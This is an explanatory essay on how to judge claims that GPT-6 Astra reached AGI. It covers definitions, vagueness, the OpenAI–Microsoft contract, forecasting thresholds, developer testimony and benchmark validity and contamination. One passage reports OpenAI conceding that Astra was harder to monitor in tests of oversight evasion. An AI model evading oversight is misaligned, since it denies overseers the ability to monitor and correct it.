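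Fourati's coherence measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. The uneven system in the example gets about 70, and the balanced one still gets 75. He applied the measure to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published, using an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence measure |
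|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

On the arithmetic mean GPT-5 looks more than halfway to AGI, but on the coherence measure it is less than a quarter of the way there. Most of the difference comes from its zero for long-term memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used one hundredth, the same scores would have given about 39%. The test results give no reason to choose one value over the other.

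Fourati also tried raising the memory score from 0 to 30 and leaving the other scores unchanged. This added three points to the arithmetic mean but lifted the coherence measure from 24% to roughly 55%. He takes the jump as a sign that fixing the weakest ability matters most. It also means the 24% figure gives little information about the other nine domains.

The size of the penalty also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning under an ordinary weighted average of that domain's parts, but 19% under a weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero on one part, adapting to changed conditions. If a tester divides intelligence finely enough, people as well as machines will score zero on some part.

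A blind adult who scored 100 in nine domains and 0 in visual processing would get 90 on the arithmetic mean, 25 on Fourati's version of the geometric mean and practically 0 on the harmonic mean. Yet nobody doubts that blind people have general intelligence. The coherence measure is therefore only as convincing as the argument that each domain is indispensable. That argument is weak for sight and much stronger for lasting memory, since a person who forgot each day's lessons could not learn a trade.

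Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark, which is closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentages are on unrelated scales and easier puzzles would have given a different match. His recommendation to publish the ordinary average alongside a stricter one is more convincing, because it lets readers see that a system's abilities are uneven without having to accept one formula.

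### Whether the word means anything without a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, raises a more basic problem. He argues that the sentence "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker has fixed four things:

- the tasks the system might face
- how often each kind of task comes up (the distribution)
- how well the system has to do
- what resources it may use, such as time, computing power and outside tools

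His first proof starts with any system that does one task well and another badly. The system can meet all the requirements if the distribution contains only the first task, but it fails if the distribution contains only the second. Whether a system is AGI therefore cannot depend on the system alone.

A second proof concerns small changes in the distribution of tasks. Suppose the standard is success on at least 95% of tasks, and a system fails only at reading handwriting. It passes in an office where 2% of tasks involve handwriting but fails in one where 6% do. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can turn a pass into a fail, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the standard allows, here 5%. A smaller change can make a system fail only if its success rate was already close to 95%.

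Both proofs are mathematically sound, but they weaken ordinary claims less than they may seem to. The first uses distributions that contain a single task, which nobody has in mind when calling a system general. Many useful words depend on a comparison in the same way. "Physically fit" means one thing for a marathon and another for weightlifting, but a person who runs, swims and lifts well is fit by any ordinary standard. Likewise, a pocket calculator isn't AGI on any sensible list of human tasks, and a machine that equalled good professionals in every field would be AGI on nearly all of them. Majumdar allows for this by letting a speaker name a range of distributions instead of one.

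His argument is stronger in intermediate cases, where sensible choices give different answers. A system might do most office work well but be unable to learn a job over several months. People who disagree about whether it is AGI may have different tasks in mind, and neither side has made a definite claim until they say which tasks they mean. Huang's September post has this defect because it gave no definition. Majumdar's argument shows that the post was too vague for anyone to check, but not that it was false.

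Majumdar also objects to "human-level" as a standard, because people differ greatly and are themselves specialists in the tasks of their own surroundings and culture. The variation among people is the problem of the comparison group, which a speaker can solve by naming the group. Their specialization matters only if "general" has to mean good at every possible task. The definitions of Morris and Hendrycks don't require that, because they use the human range as the standard.

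Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The same is true of simpler questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. Engineers still test particular programs and estimate how often they fail, and evaluators can do the same with a particular AI system once they have settled on the tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

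In September 2026 the AGI Society published a table assessing GPT-6 Astra against proposed tests of general intelligence, including Turing's game, recent benchmarks, and ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. According to Diario TI, the review distinguishes direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable test. The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra has reached AGI.

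Without these distinctions, a reader could mistake a missing test for a failed one. The same caution applies to the verdicts below, which cover the definitions in this section and two simpler standards. The first is breadth alone, which Agüera y Arcas has in mind. The second is the "competent" stage, the first of four stages of AGI described by Forrester, a research and advisory firm. A system at this stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision.

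| Definition | Direct evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | One model writes, programs, does mathematics and operates a computer | Yes |
| Forrester's "competent" stage | Forrester's own assessment | Yes, according to Forrester |
| OpenAI's charter | Three tests of computer work | Untested |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No full score is possible | Untested, and no pass mark |
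| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" | No comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Untested |
| ARC Prize's learning efficiency | A strong result on one benchmark | Untested for most skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | No score across all ten | Untested, but probably no |
| Bach's compact learner | Vast training data and computing power | No |

Both positive verdicts come from undemanding definitions. Many earlier language models also had breadth, so breadth is no reason to date AGI to Astra's launch. Forrester's stage requires competence only within a specific domain, whereas most people take the "G" in AGI to mean more than one. Morris and colleagues also use the word "competent", but they mean matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which is a much higher standard.

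Astra's results on computer tasks are the evidence most relevant to the charter's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. These results show progress towards autonomy, but they compare Astra with a perfect score or an older model, while the charter's definition requires a comparison with the people who do the work, across most of the economy.

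The probable "no" for the ten domains is an inference from a reported limit on Astra's memory. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts call Astra an early form of AGI but concede that it retains what it learns for only one session. If they are right, Astra would score low on long-term memory storage unless the testers allowed extra memory software, and one low score would keep its total below 100.

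ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI after testing it, though it told Information Age that the model represents "meaningful progress towards generalisation". It held back because the games, as Live Science explains, are closed worlds with fixed rules and do not capture the open-ended complexity of real life.

Astra cannot attempt some older tests alone because it has no body. The coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "grease a car" and "have a fight" as well as read Shakespeare, according to *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* in Scientific American. If somebody connected Astra to a robot, the result would describe the combination.

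### Why results from different models don't add up

The AGI Society uses evidence from earlier GPT models for two entries in its table, Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. This evidence makes it more likely that Astra would pass, since a newer model usually keeps most of its predecessors' abilities, but the results can still differ. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-5 won a smaller share of its Turing games than the older GPT-4.5, possibly because its games were longer.

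A newer model's success isn't necessarily evidence of Astra's ability either. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof. Astra then translated the argument into a formal language and checked it. When the AGI Society published its review, mathematicians had not yet independently confirmed the result.

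These successes belong to three separate systems: GPT-4.5 passes for human, the internal model proves theorems, and Astra solves unfamiliar games. AGI means one machine, so the three results together don't show that it exists. A company could build a single product that sends each request to whichever model handles it best. That product might count as AGI, but someone would have to test it as a whole, because it could send a request to the wrong model or lose information on the way.

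The same caution applies to different versions of Astra. According to Diario TI, OpenAI ran its evaluations in research settings or through its interface for programmers, and it warns that the model may behave differently in ChatGPT, where the instructions and tools differ. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also reserves the model's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities for a small group of vetted users. Ordinary subscribers therefore cannot use everything the launch results describe, and a claim about Astra should specify which version and tools produced the score.

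## Whether there is a moment of crossing, and who could declare it

Huang and Brockman both dated the arrival of AGI to about September 2026. That date implies that Astra qualified as AGI and earlier models did not. But if progress comes in small steps, it is hard to see how any one step could make the difference. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, yet a million grains clearly make a heap.

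Suppose a company builds 1,001 versions of a model, numbered 0 to 1,000. Version 0 follows a short script, like ELIZA. Version 1,000 can do any mental work an educated adult can, and learns a new trade just as quickly. Each version is so slightly better than the last that users can't tell the two apart.

1. Version 0 is not AGI.
2. If a version is not AGI, the next one isn't either, because so small an improvement can't make the difference.
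3. Therefore version 1,000 is not AGI.

The conclusion is false, although both premises look true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* points out that the reasoning works equally well in reverse. If version 1,000 is AGI, so is version 999, and by repeating this step we eventually conclude that the script is AGI too.

### Three accounts of the crossing

The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the second premise. On his view, there is an exact version, say number 612, that is AGI although number 611 is not, and nobody can find out which one it is. The way people use the word fixes the line, but nobody can know every detail of that use or how it does so. Close to the line, a correct answer is also partly luck, because someone who rightly calls version 612 AGI would have said the same of version 611 and been wrong.

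If Williamson is correct, the ordinary rule that every statement is true or false applies to "AGI arrived in September 2026", whatever anyone thinks. If Astra is only just on one side of the line, nobody can know which. The main objection is that people use "AGI" loosely and inconsistently, so it is hard to believe that this usage determines one exact version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the line may move as usage changes. A model that falls short in 2026 might have qualified by the usage of 2005.

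*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning. Speakers never settled exactly where the line goes, so there are many acceptable ways to draw it. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose only three lines were acceptable, and models first crossed one in March 2023, another in September 2026 and the last in May 2029.

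| Statement | 2023 line | 2026 line | 2029 line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI had arrived by the end of 2022 | False | False | False | False |
| AGI arrived in September 2026 | False | True | False | Neither |
| AGI had arrived by the end of 2029 | True | True | True | True |
| There was a month in which AGI arrived | True | True | True | True |

The last row shows the strangest consequence of Fine's account. It is true that AGI arrived in some month, but it is not true of any particular month that AGI arrived then. On this account, Huang picks one acceptable line in the post and treats it as the only one. Fine later gave up this approach for one in which vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases, not just to a single case.

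The third account, fuzzy logic, replaces truth and falsity with a continuum from perfect truth to perfect falsity, so a statement can be half true (Williamson 2016). The inference from each model in the series to the next is then almost perfectly reliable, but the small errors add up over a thousand steps. This account suits a technology that improves gradually, and Brockman's spring estimate of "70 to 80% there" sounds like a degree of truth.

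Degrees of truth give odd results for dates, however. In a common version of fuzzy logic, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, and "A and B" takes the lower of the two degrees. Suppose the best model was AGI to degree 0.4 in July, 0.5 in August and 0.6 in September. "AGI arrived in September" means that September's best model was AGI and August's was not, so its degree is the lower of 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.5. "AGI arrived in August" also gets 0.5 by the same calculation. Joining the two statements with "and" gives 0.5 again, even though AGI can have first arrived in only one of those months.

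Fine raised this kind of objection with a patch of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are each unclear, but "it is pink and red" is plainly false, because no way of drawing the line makes it both. Someone who thinks truth comes in degrees can change the rule for "and", but then the degrees of truth of two statements no longer determine the degree of truth of their combination.

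The paradox depends on small steps, but companies don't release a thousand nearly identical models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen clearly short of general intelligence and Astra were clearly past it, OpenAI's arrival date would be true on all three accounts, and people could know it. A claim about a date therefore needs evidence of a large jump as well as a high level. Astra beat Sol by about seven points on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer. By itself, that looks more like one step in a series than a jump across the whole unclear region.

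### Clear cases, sudden changes and uneven ability

In their *Nature* commentary, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is "inevitably arbitrary" but that people can recognise clear examples without one. Humans have general intelligence, for instance, and pocket calculators don't. Similarly, midnight is night even though night has no first minute. A blurred boundary therefore doesn't make AGI meaningless, but it doesn't justify putting the boundary anywhere one likes.

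Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes close to the first mistake. According to Information Age, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said that declaring it would have no significance, and preferred to speak of a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". But a gradual change can still produce a difference that matters, as it does when a child grows into an adult.

People can also disagree about what the series should measure. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table big enough to store a suitable answer to every possible typed input. He argues that the table would perform perfectly without being intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers. If he is right, a series of models that improve only in performance might never reach a clear case of intelligence.

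Some abilities do arrive at a particular moment. A machine has either proved a given theorem or it hasn't. Small neural networks that learn arithmetic puzzles sometimes memorise their training examples, score poorly on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply, an effect researchers call grokking. In other cases the scoring creates the jump. Suppose a model has to give ten-digit answers and its errors on each digit are independent:

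| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Progress in arithmetic can look sudden if a tester counts only fully correct answers, and steady if the tester counts correct digits. Both scores measure something real, and an accountant would care about fully correct answers. But general intelligence consists of many abilities, so even if each appeared suddenly, a system could acquire them one at a time over years.

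Uneven ability is a separate problem from vagueness. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Neither score was borderline, and more exact measurement would not have settled whether the model was generally intelligent, because people would still have had to decide how much memory matters. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also wants consistency. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes his view that a system that is brilliant in one setting and helpless in another falls short, however broad it is.

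### Judging the moment in retrospect

Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to Astra. Bauschard calls this a historical claim and compares it to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many features phones have now.

The philosopher Arthur Danto studied such claims in the 1960s. He used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an earlier event in terms of a later one, such as "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618." Nobody could have known this in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto imagined a perfect chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including what people think. Even this chronicler could not have written the sentence then.

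"Astra began the AGI era" is a narrative sentence, and its truth depends on what happens later. If progress stopped in 2027, or if a completely different kind of machine took over, historians might decide that Astra began nothing. By contrast, nothing that happens in 2029 can change whether Astra could learn a trade as well as a person in September 2026, though a later test might reveal an ability that everyone had missed. Brockman's remark mixes the two kinds of claim. The creation of AGI sounds like a fact about a machine, but he supports it with a prediction about how people will remember the period.

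Bauschard notes that a claim about an era is harder to prove false. Brockman's wording makes it harder still, because he said only that it "might" be this model and allowed for the ones before and after. He could have made a checkable forecast, such as that in September 2029 most of fifty named historians of technology will date AGI to a model released in 2026, though even a correct forecast would show only what the historians believed.

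Others at his company have suggested an earlier date. In *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), a conversation published a month before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief futurist explains why he thinks society may already have crossed into an AGI era without fully recognising it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) doubts that there will be a single moment when everything changes.

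### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

When a vague word has legal consequences, institutions usually set a cutoff. In many countries people can vote from their eighteenth birthday, although political judgement develops gradually. Such a cutoff is useful if people can apply it and it suits its purpose.

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft needed a threshold for AGI because their partnership, announced in 2019, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for such a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits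 owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profits are easier to check than general intelligence. But the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, so the parties could still have argued about a forecast. The test also didn't measure intelligence, since a narrow program could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements, and a generally intelligent one could earn little if competitors offered the same thing for less.

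Under a new agreement between the companies, which Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models made after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

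The companies announced their latest amendment to the agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

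Brockman supported that reading at Astra's launch. The New Stack, quoted by Siegler, reported that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest a weak one. By September 2026, Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without triggering a panel review or giving Microsoft that reason to object.

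### Forecasters' tests and a framework for judging claims

Forecasters also need a defined threshold, because someone has to decide whose prediction was right. To count as "weakly general AI" on the forecasting website Metaculus, a single system must pass a demanding typed Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

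The system has to be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so a company can't qualify by bundling four separate programs. A fixed list of tests can leave the question open for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. For example, a model could prove new theorems and still not settle the question because nobody had tested it on the 1984 video game on the list. A predicted date is therefore partly a guess about when somebody will run the tests.

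The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a vote instead. It asks its panelists to estimate the chance that most of them will agree by a certain date that AGI exists. Nobody has to write a complete definition, and the panel can consider abilities that a list might have missed. But the result depends on who sits on the panel and how its members understand the word. If they gradually lowered their standard for AGI, a majority could form without any improvement in the machines. A majority rule also turns a slow change of opinion into a sudden event when support rises from 50% to 51%.

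Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a way to judge the definitions themselves. The work belongs to design science, a field in which researchers create a tool for a practical problem and then evaluate it. The framework has five criteria, each rated low, partial or high:

- **Testability:** whether competent judges could agree on a test that a system might fail.
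- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth across fields chosen in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions.
- **Autonomy:** whether it explains if the system must set its own goals.
- **Comparison:** whether it names the people or other standard that the system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

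A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal against it, and who may revise it. The audit has no score, because a financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong. Aguilera Briones gives these ratings:

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
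| Better than people at a set of cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first definition does badly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people the system is compared with. Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim can pass under the first definition with a favourable set of tasks, but the last three definitions don't support it. Someone who makes this claim borrows the "well-educated adult" from the ten-domain test but doesn't require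 the system to match that adult in every domain. These results use evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't settle the case for Astra.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings alone, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other judges would assign the same ratings. The definition in the first row is a composite of popular claims, so readers can infer little about any particular author from its low ratings. The criteria are still useful as a checklist. Huang's September post would fail all five because it contained no definition.

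The framework is meant for giving public verdicts, and other purposes may need a different threshold. As Aguilera Briones notes, someone who wants to trigger safety measures early should accept some false alarms. A threshold that allows for false alarms would be a poor basis for a public verdict. A single threshold for AGI therefore may not serve investors, regulators and scientists equally well.

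### How much a developer's word is worth

A developer such as OpenAI knows things that outsiders don't, because it can examine Astra's training data, unpublished failures and more capable internal models. It also has a lot of money at stake. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. When Brockman spoke, investors valued the company at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

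A reader can weigh such testimony by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a reader gives the claim a 20% chance before hearing from the company. If an executive would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 1.5, and the reader should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If a speaker with nothing to gain would also make the claim 90% of the time when it was true, but only 10% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 9, and the reader should raise the estimate to about 69%. The example shows why a financial interest weakens testimony even when the speaker is sincere.

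A statement can also be more believable because it goes against the speaker's interest. Axios reports that OpenAI admitted Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A company about to sell a model has little reason to invent that problem. The AGI claim is less convincing because it helps the product, although it may also bring closer regulation and add to public hostility towards AI.

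Company filings, in which firms tell investors what they expect to affect their business, give another comparison. Caporal, in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, reports on a search of American filings up to 14 October 2026. None of Nvidia's 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023 mentions AGI. The company's only mention in any filing is a quotation from SoftBank's chairman in a press release. This is weak evidence that Nvidia doubts Huang's claim, because most of those reports came out before he first made it in March. But the reports also don't contain the evidence missing from his post.

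Someone without a model to sell may still have other interests. When Forrester declared that AGI had arrived, it used a definition it had published 13 months earlier, so it could not have tailored that definition to Astra's results. But it sells research on the subject, and its definition requires much less than most people expect of AGI.

Private access helps most with specific facts, such as how often Astra fails at a task or whether a test question appeared in its training data. It helps much less with deciding whether Astra has reached general intelligence. Even if OpenAI knew all of Astra's abilities exactly, it would have no special authority over how much memory should count towards general intelligence, or which adults the model has to match. Its engineers can report what they measured, and other people can apply their own definitions.

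That works only if outsiders can check the measurements. Brockman told reporters that the US government had looked at Astra before its release and asked for no changes. But according to The Next Web, this review is voluntary for developers, and agencies have no power to approve or refuse a model. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. A developer that wanted more trust could let independent testers use the same version that produced its own results, agree on a definition and pass mark beforehand, and let the testers publish failures as well as successes.

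## What a benchmark score can show about general ability

Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than an executive's impression, but a score describes only one set of tasks, and getting from there to AGI takes several inferences. Suppose a model sits a physics exam with 100 questions:

1. The model's answers match the answer key on 90 questions.
2. The model can therefore solve physics problems of this kind.
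3. It can solve them because it has a general ability, which would also help it in other subjects.
4. It will therefore do well at work outside the exam, such as finding out why a laboratory instrument gives wrong readings.

Ninety matching answers don't show that the model can solve physics problems if it saw the questions during training, a problem researchers call contamination. The answer key may also contain mistakes, or the questions may be a poor sample of physics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

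A model that reliably solves exam problems may still lack general ability, because the exam may measure something else. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice papers could learn, for instance, that the longest option is usually right. If most questions test textbook facts, the exam measures memory more than reasoning.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) argues that benchmarks mostly measure competence in "closed worlds", where someone has specified the task in advance. An exam question supplies the facts the student needs and has a right answer, but a technician with a faulty instrument has to decide which facts to look for, and may have to choose between a quick repair and a lasting one. Fletcher and Vu Khan therefore consider benchmark results probably necessary for a claim of AGI, but insufficient.

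A benchmark can have poor construct validity, which means it is a poor measure of the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues apply it to AI by separating the ability from the task and the scoring rule. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the key.

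Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about a third of the papers included a comparison with people. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Second reviewers reread 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, so these percentages are approximate.

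Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. This matters because many hard benchmarks are small, which makes their scores imprecise. If a model solves 36 of 40 tasks (90%), and the tasks are a random sample of their kind, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 77% and 96%.

### Competence and performance

A score can also make a system look less able than it is. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who knows English well still makes mistakes when tired. Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to machines, defining a system's competence as its capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions and its performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. A student can perform well without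 competence by cheating, or know the subject and still fail because of anxiety.

Psychologists who study people recognize that someone can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models almost always use this distinction between performance and ability to discount successes, and rarely to question failures.

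Test conditions can cause some failures. For example, language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Software splits text into chunks called tokens before the model receives it, so the input may be "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than ten letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a problem with perception, since the model has no direct access to the letters. A model may therefore miscount them even if it is able to count.

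*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from child psychology. In a false-belief test, a child has to predict what someone with a false belief will do, such as a girl who wrongly thinks her toy is still in the box where she left it. The child may fail because the wording of the question is confusing. Likewise, a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may fail to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, because researchers often give human participants instructions and practice rounds but give the model only the question.

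A defender of AI could use this distinction to explain away any failure, so the explanation needs its own test. If tokens caused the miscount, the model should do better when the letters have spaces between them. If it still fails under every reasonable change of format, the simpler conclusion is that it can't count letters.

Varying the conditions of a test can also expose weak successes. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that several studies have found that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can drastically change a model's score. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) systematically varies a problem's size, wording and amount of irrelevant information while keeping its logical structure fixed, which produces a profile of the conditions under which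 a model succeeds. Letting the models reason in steps before answering extended the range of problems they could solve, but substantial failures remained.

Whether competence or performance matters more depends on the claim. One clear demonstration under ideal conditions may be enough to refute the claim that only humans have an ability. Performance matters more for OpenAI's charter definition, which requires systems that do better than people at paid work, because an employer gains little from an ability that appears only when an expert has written the prompt.

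### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio applies to test results as it does to an executive's claim. Suppose a reader again starts from a 20% chance that a system has general ability. Suppose also that systems with general ability pass a test 90% of the time and systems without it pass 60% of the time, because memorised answers or exam technique can be enough to pass. A pass then raises the chance only to about 27%, as the executive's claim did.

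Suppose that on a stricter test, systems without general ability pass only 5% of the time. Among 1,000 systems, of which 200 have the ability, 180 able systems and 40 others pass, so a pass raises the chance of general ability to 180 in 220, or about 82%. An able system has a 90% chance of passing either test, so the difference between the two results comes entirely from how easily a system without the ability could pass.

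The same calculation applies to failures. On the stricter test, 20 systems with general ability and 760 without it fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a system has general ability from 20% to about 3%. But if faulty questions made 60% of the able systems fail, or 120 of them, a failure would lower that chance only to about 14%.

A company that announces a new model usually reports many scores at once. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the passes, such as the 1.5 on the easier test, assumes that only general ability links the results. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a system's training data included all the tests. A system without general ability passes every test if the data included them and passes each one 20% of the time if not, so its overall chance of passing a single test is still 60%. Suppose also that able systems have a 10% chance of failing every test because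 of the answer format, and otherwise pass them all. The table shows the chance of general ability after a run of passes.

| Passes in a row | If the results are independent | If the tests share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 65% | 31% |
| 10 | 94% | 31% |

After a system has passed a few tests, leaked answers explain the results almost as well as general ability does, and another pass on a leaked test cannot show which explanation is right. This matters for any argument that rests on many results together, such as the "cascade of evidence" in Chen and colleagues' commentary. A test whose answers could not have leaked would be much more useful. If a system without general ability had a 20% chance of passing it and an able system had a 90% chance, one pass would raise the probability of general ability from 31% to about 67%.

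### What three audits found

The figures in that example are invented, but faulty and leaked tasks are common in real benchmarks. In 2026 reviewers found serious flaws in three benchmarks that companies had used to show progress in programming and mathematics.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired program, and has to write the repair. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version, with three engineers reviewing each task.

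OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct repair that used another name would have failed.

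The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, and their progress had slowed. Problems with the test probably explain part of that slowdown.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this option, a detail that apparently came from its training. A capable model can therefore fail a flawed task because it has never seen the answer, while a model that has seen it can pass.

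OpenAI looked for more contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. These results show that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

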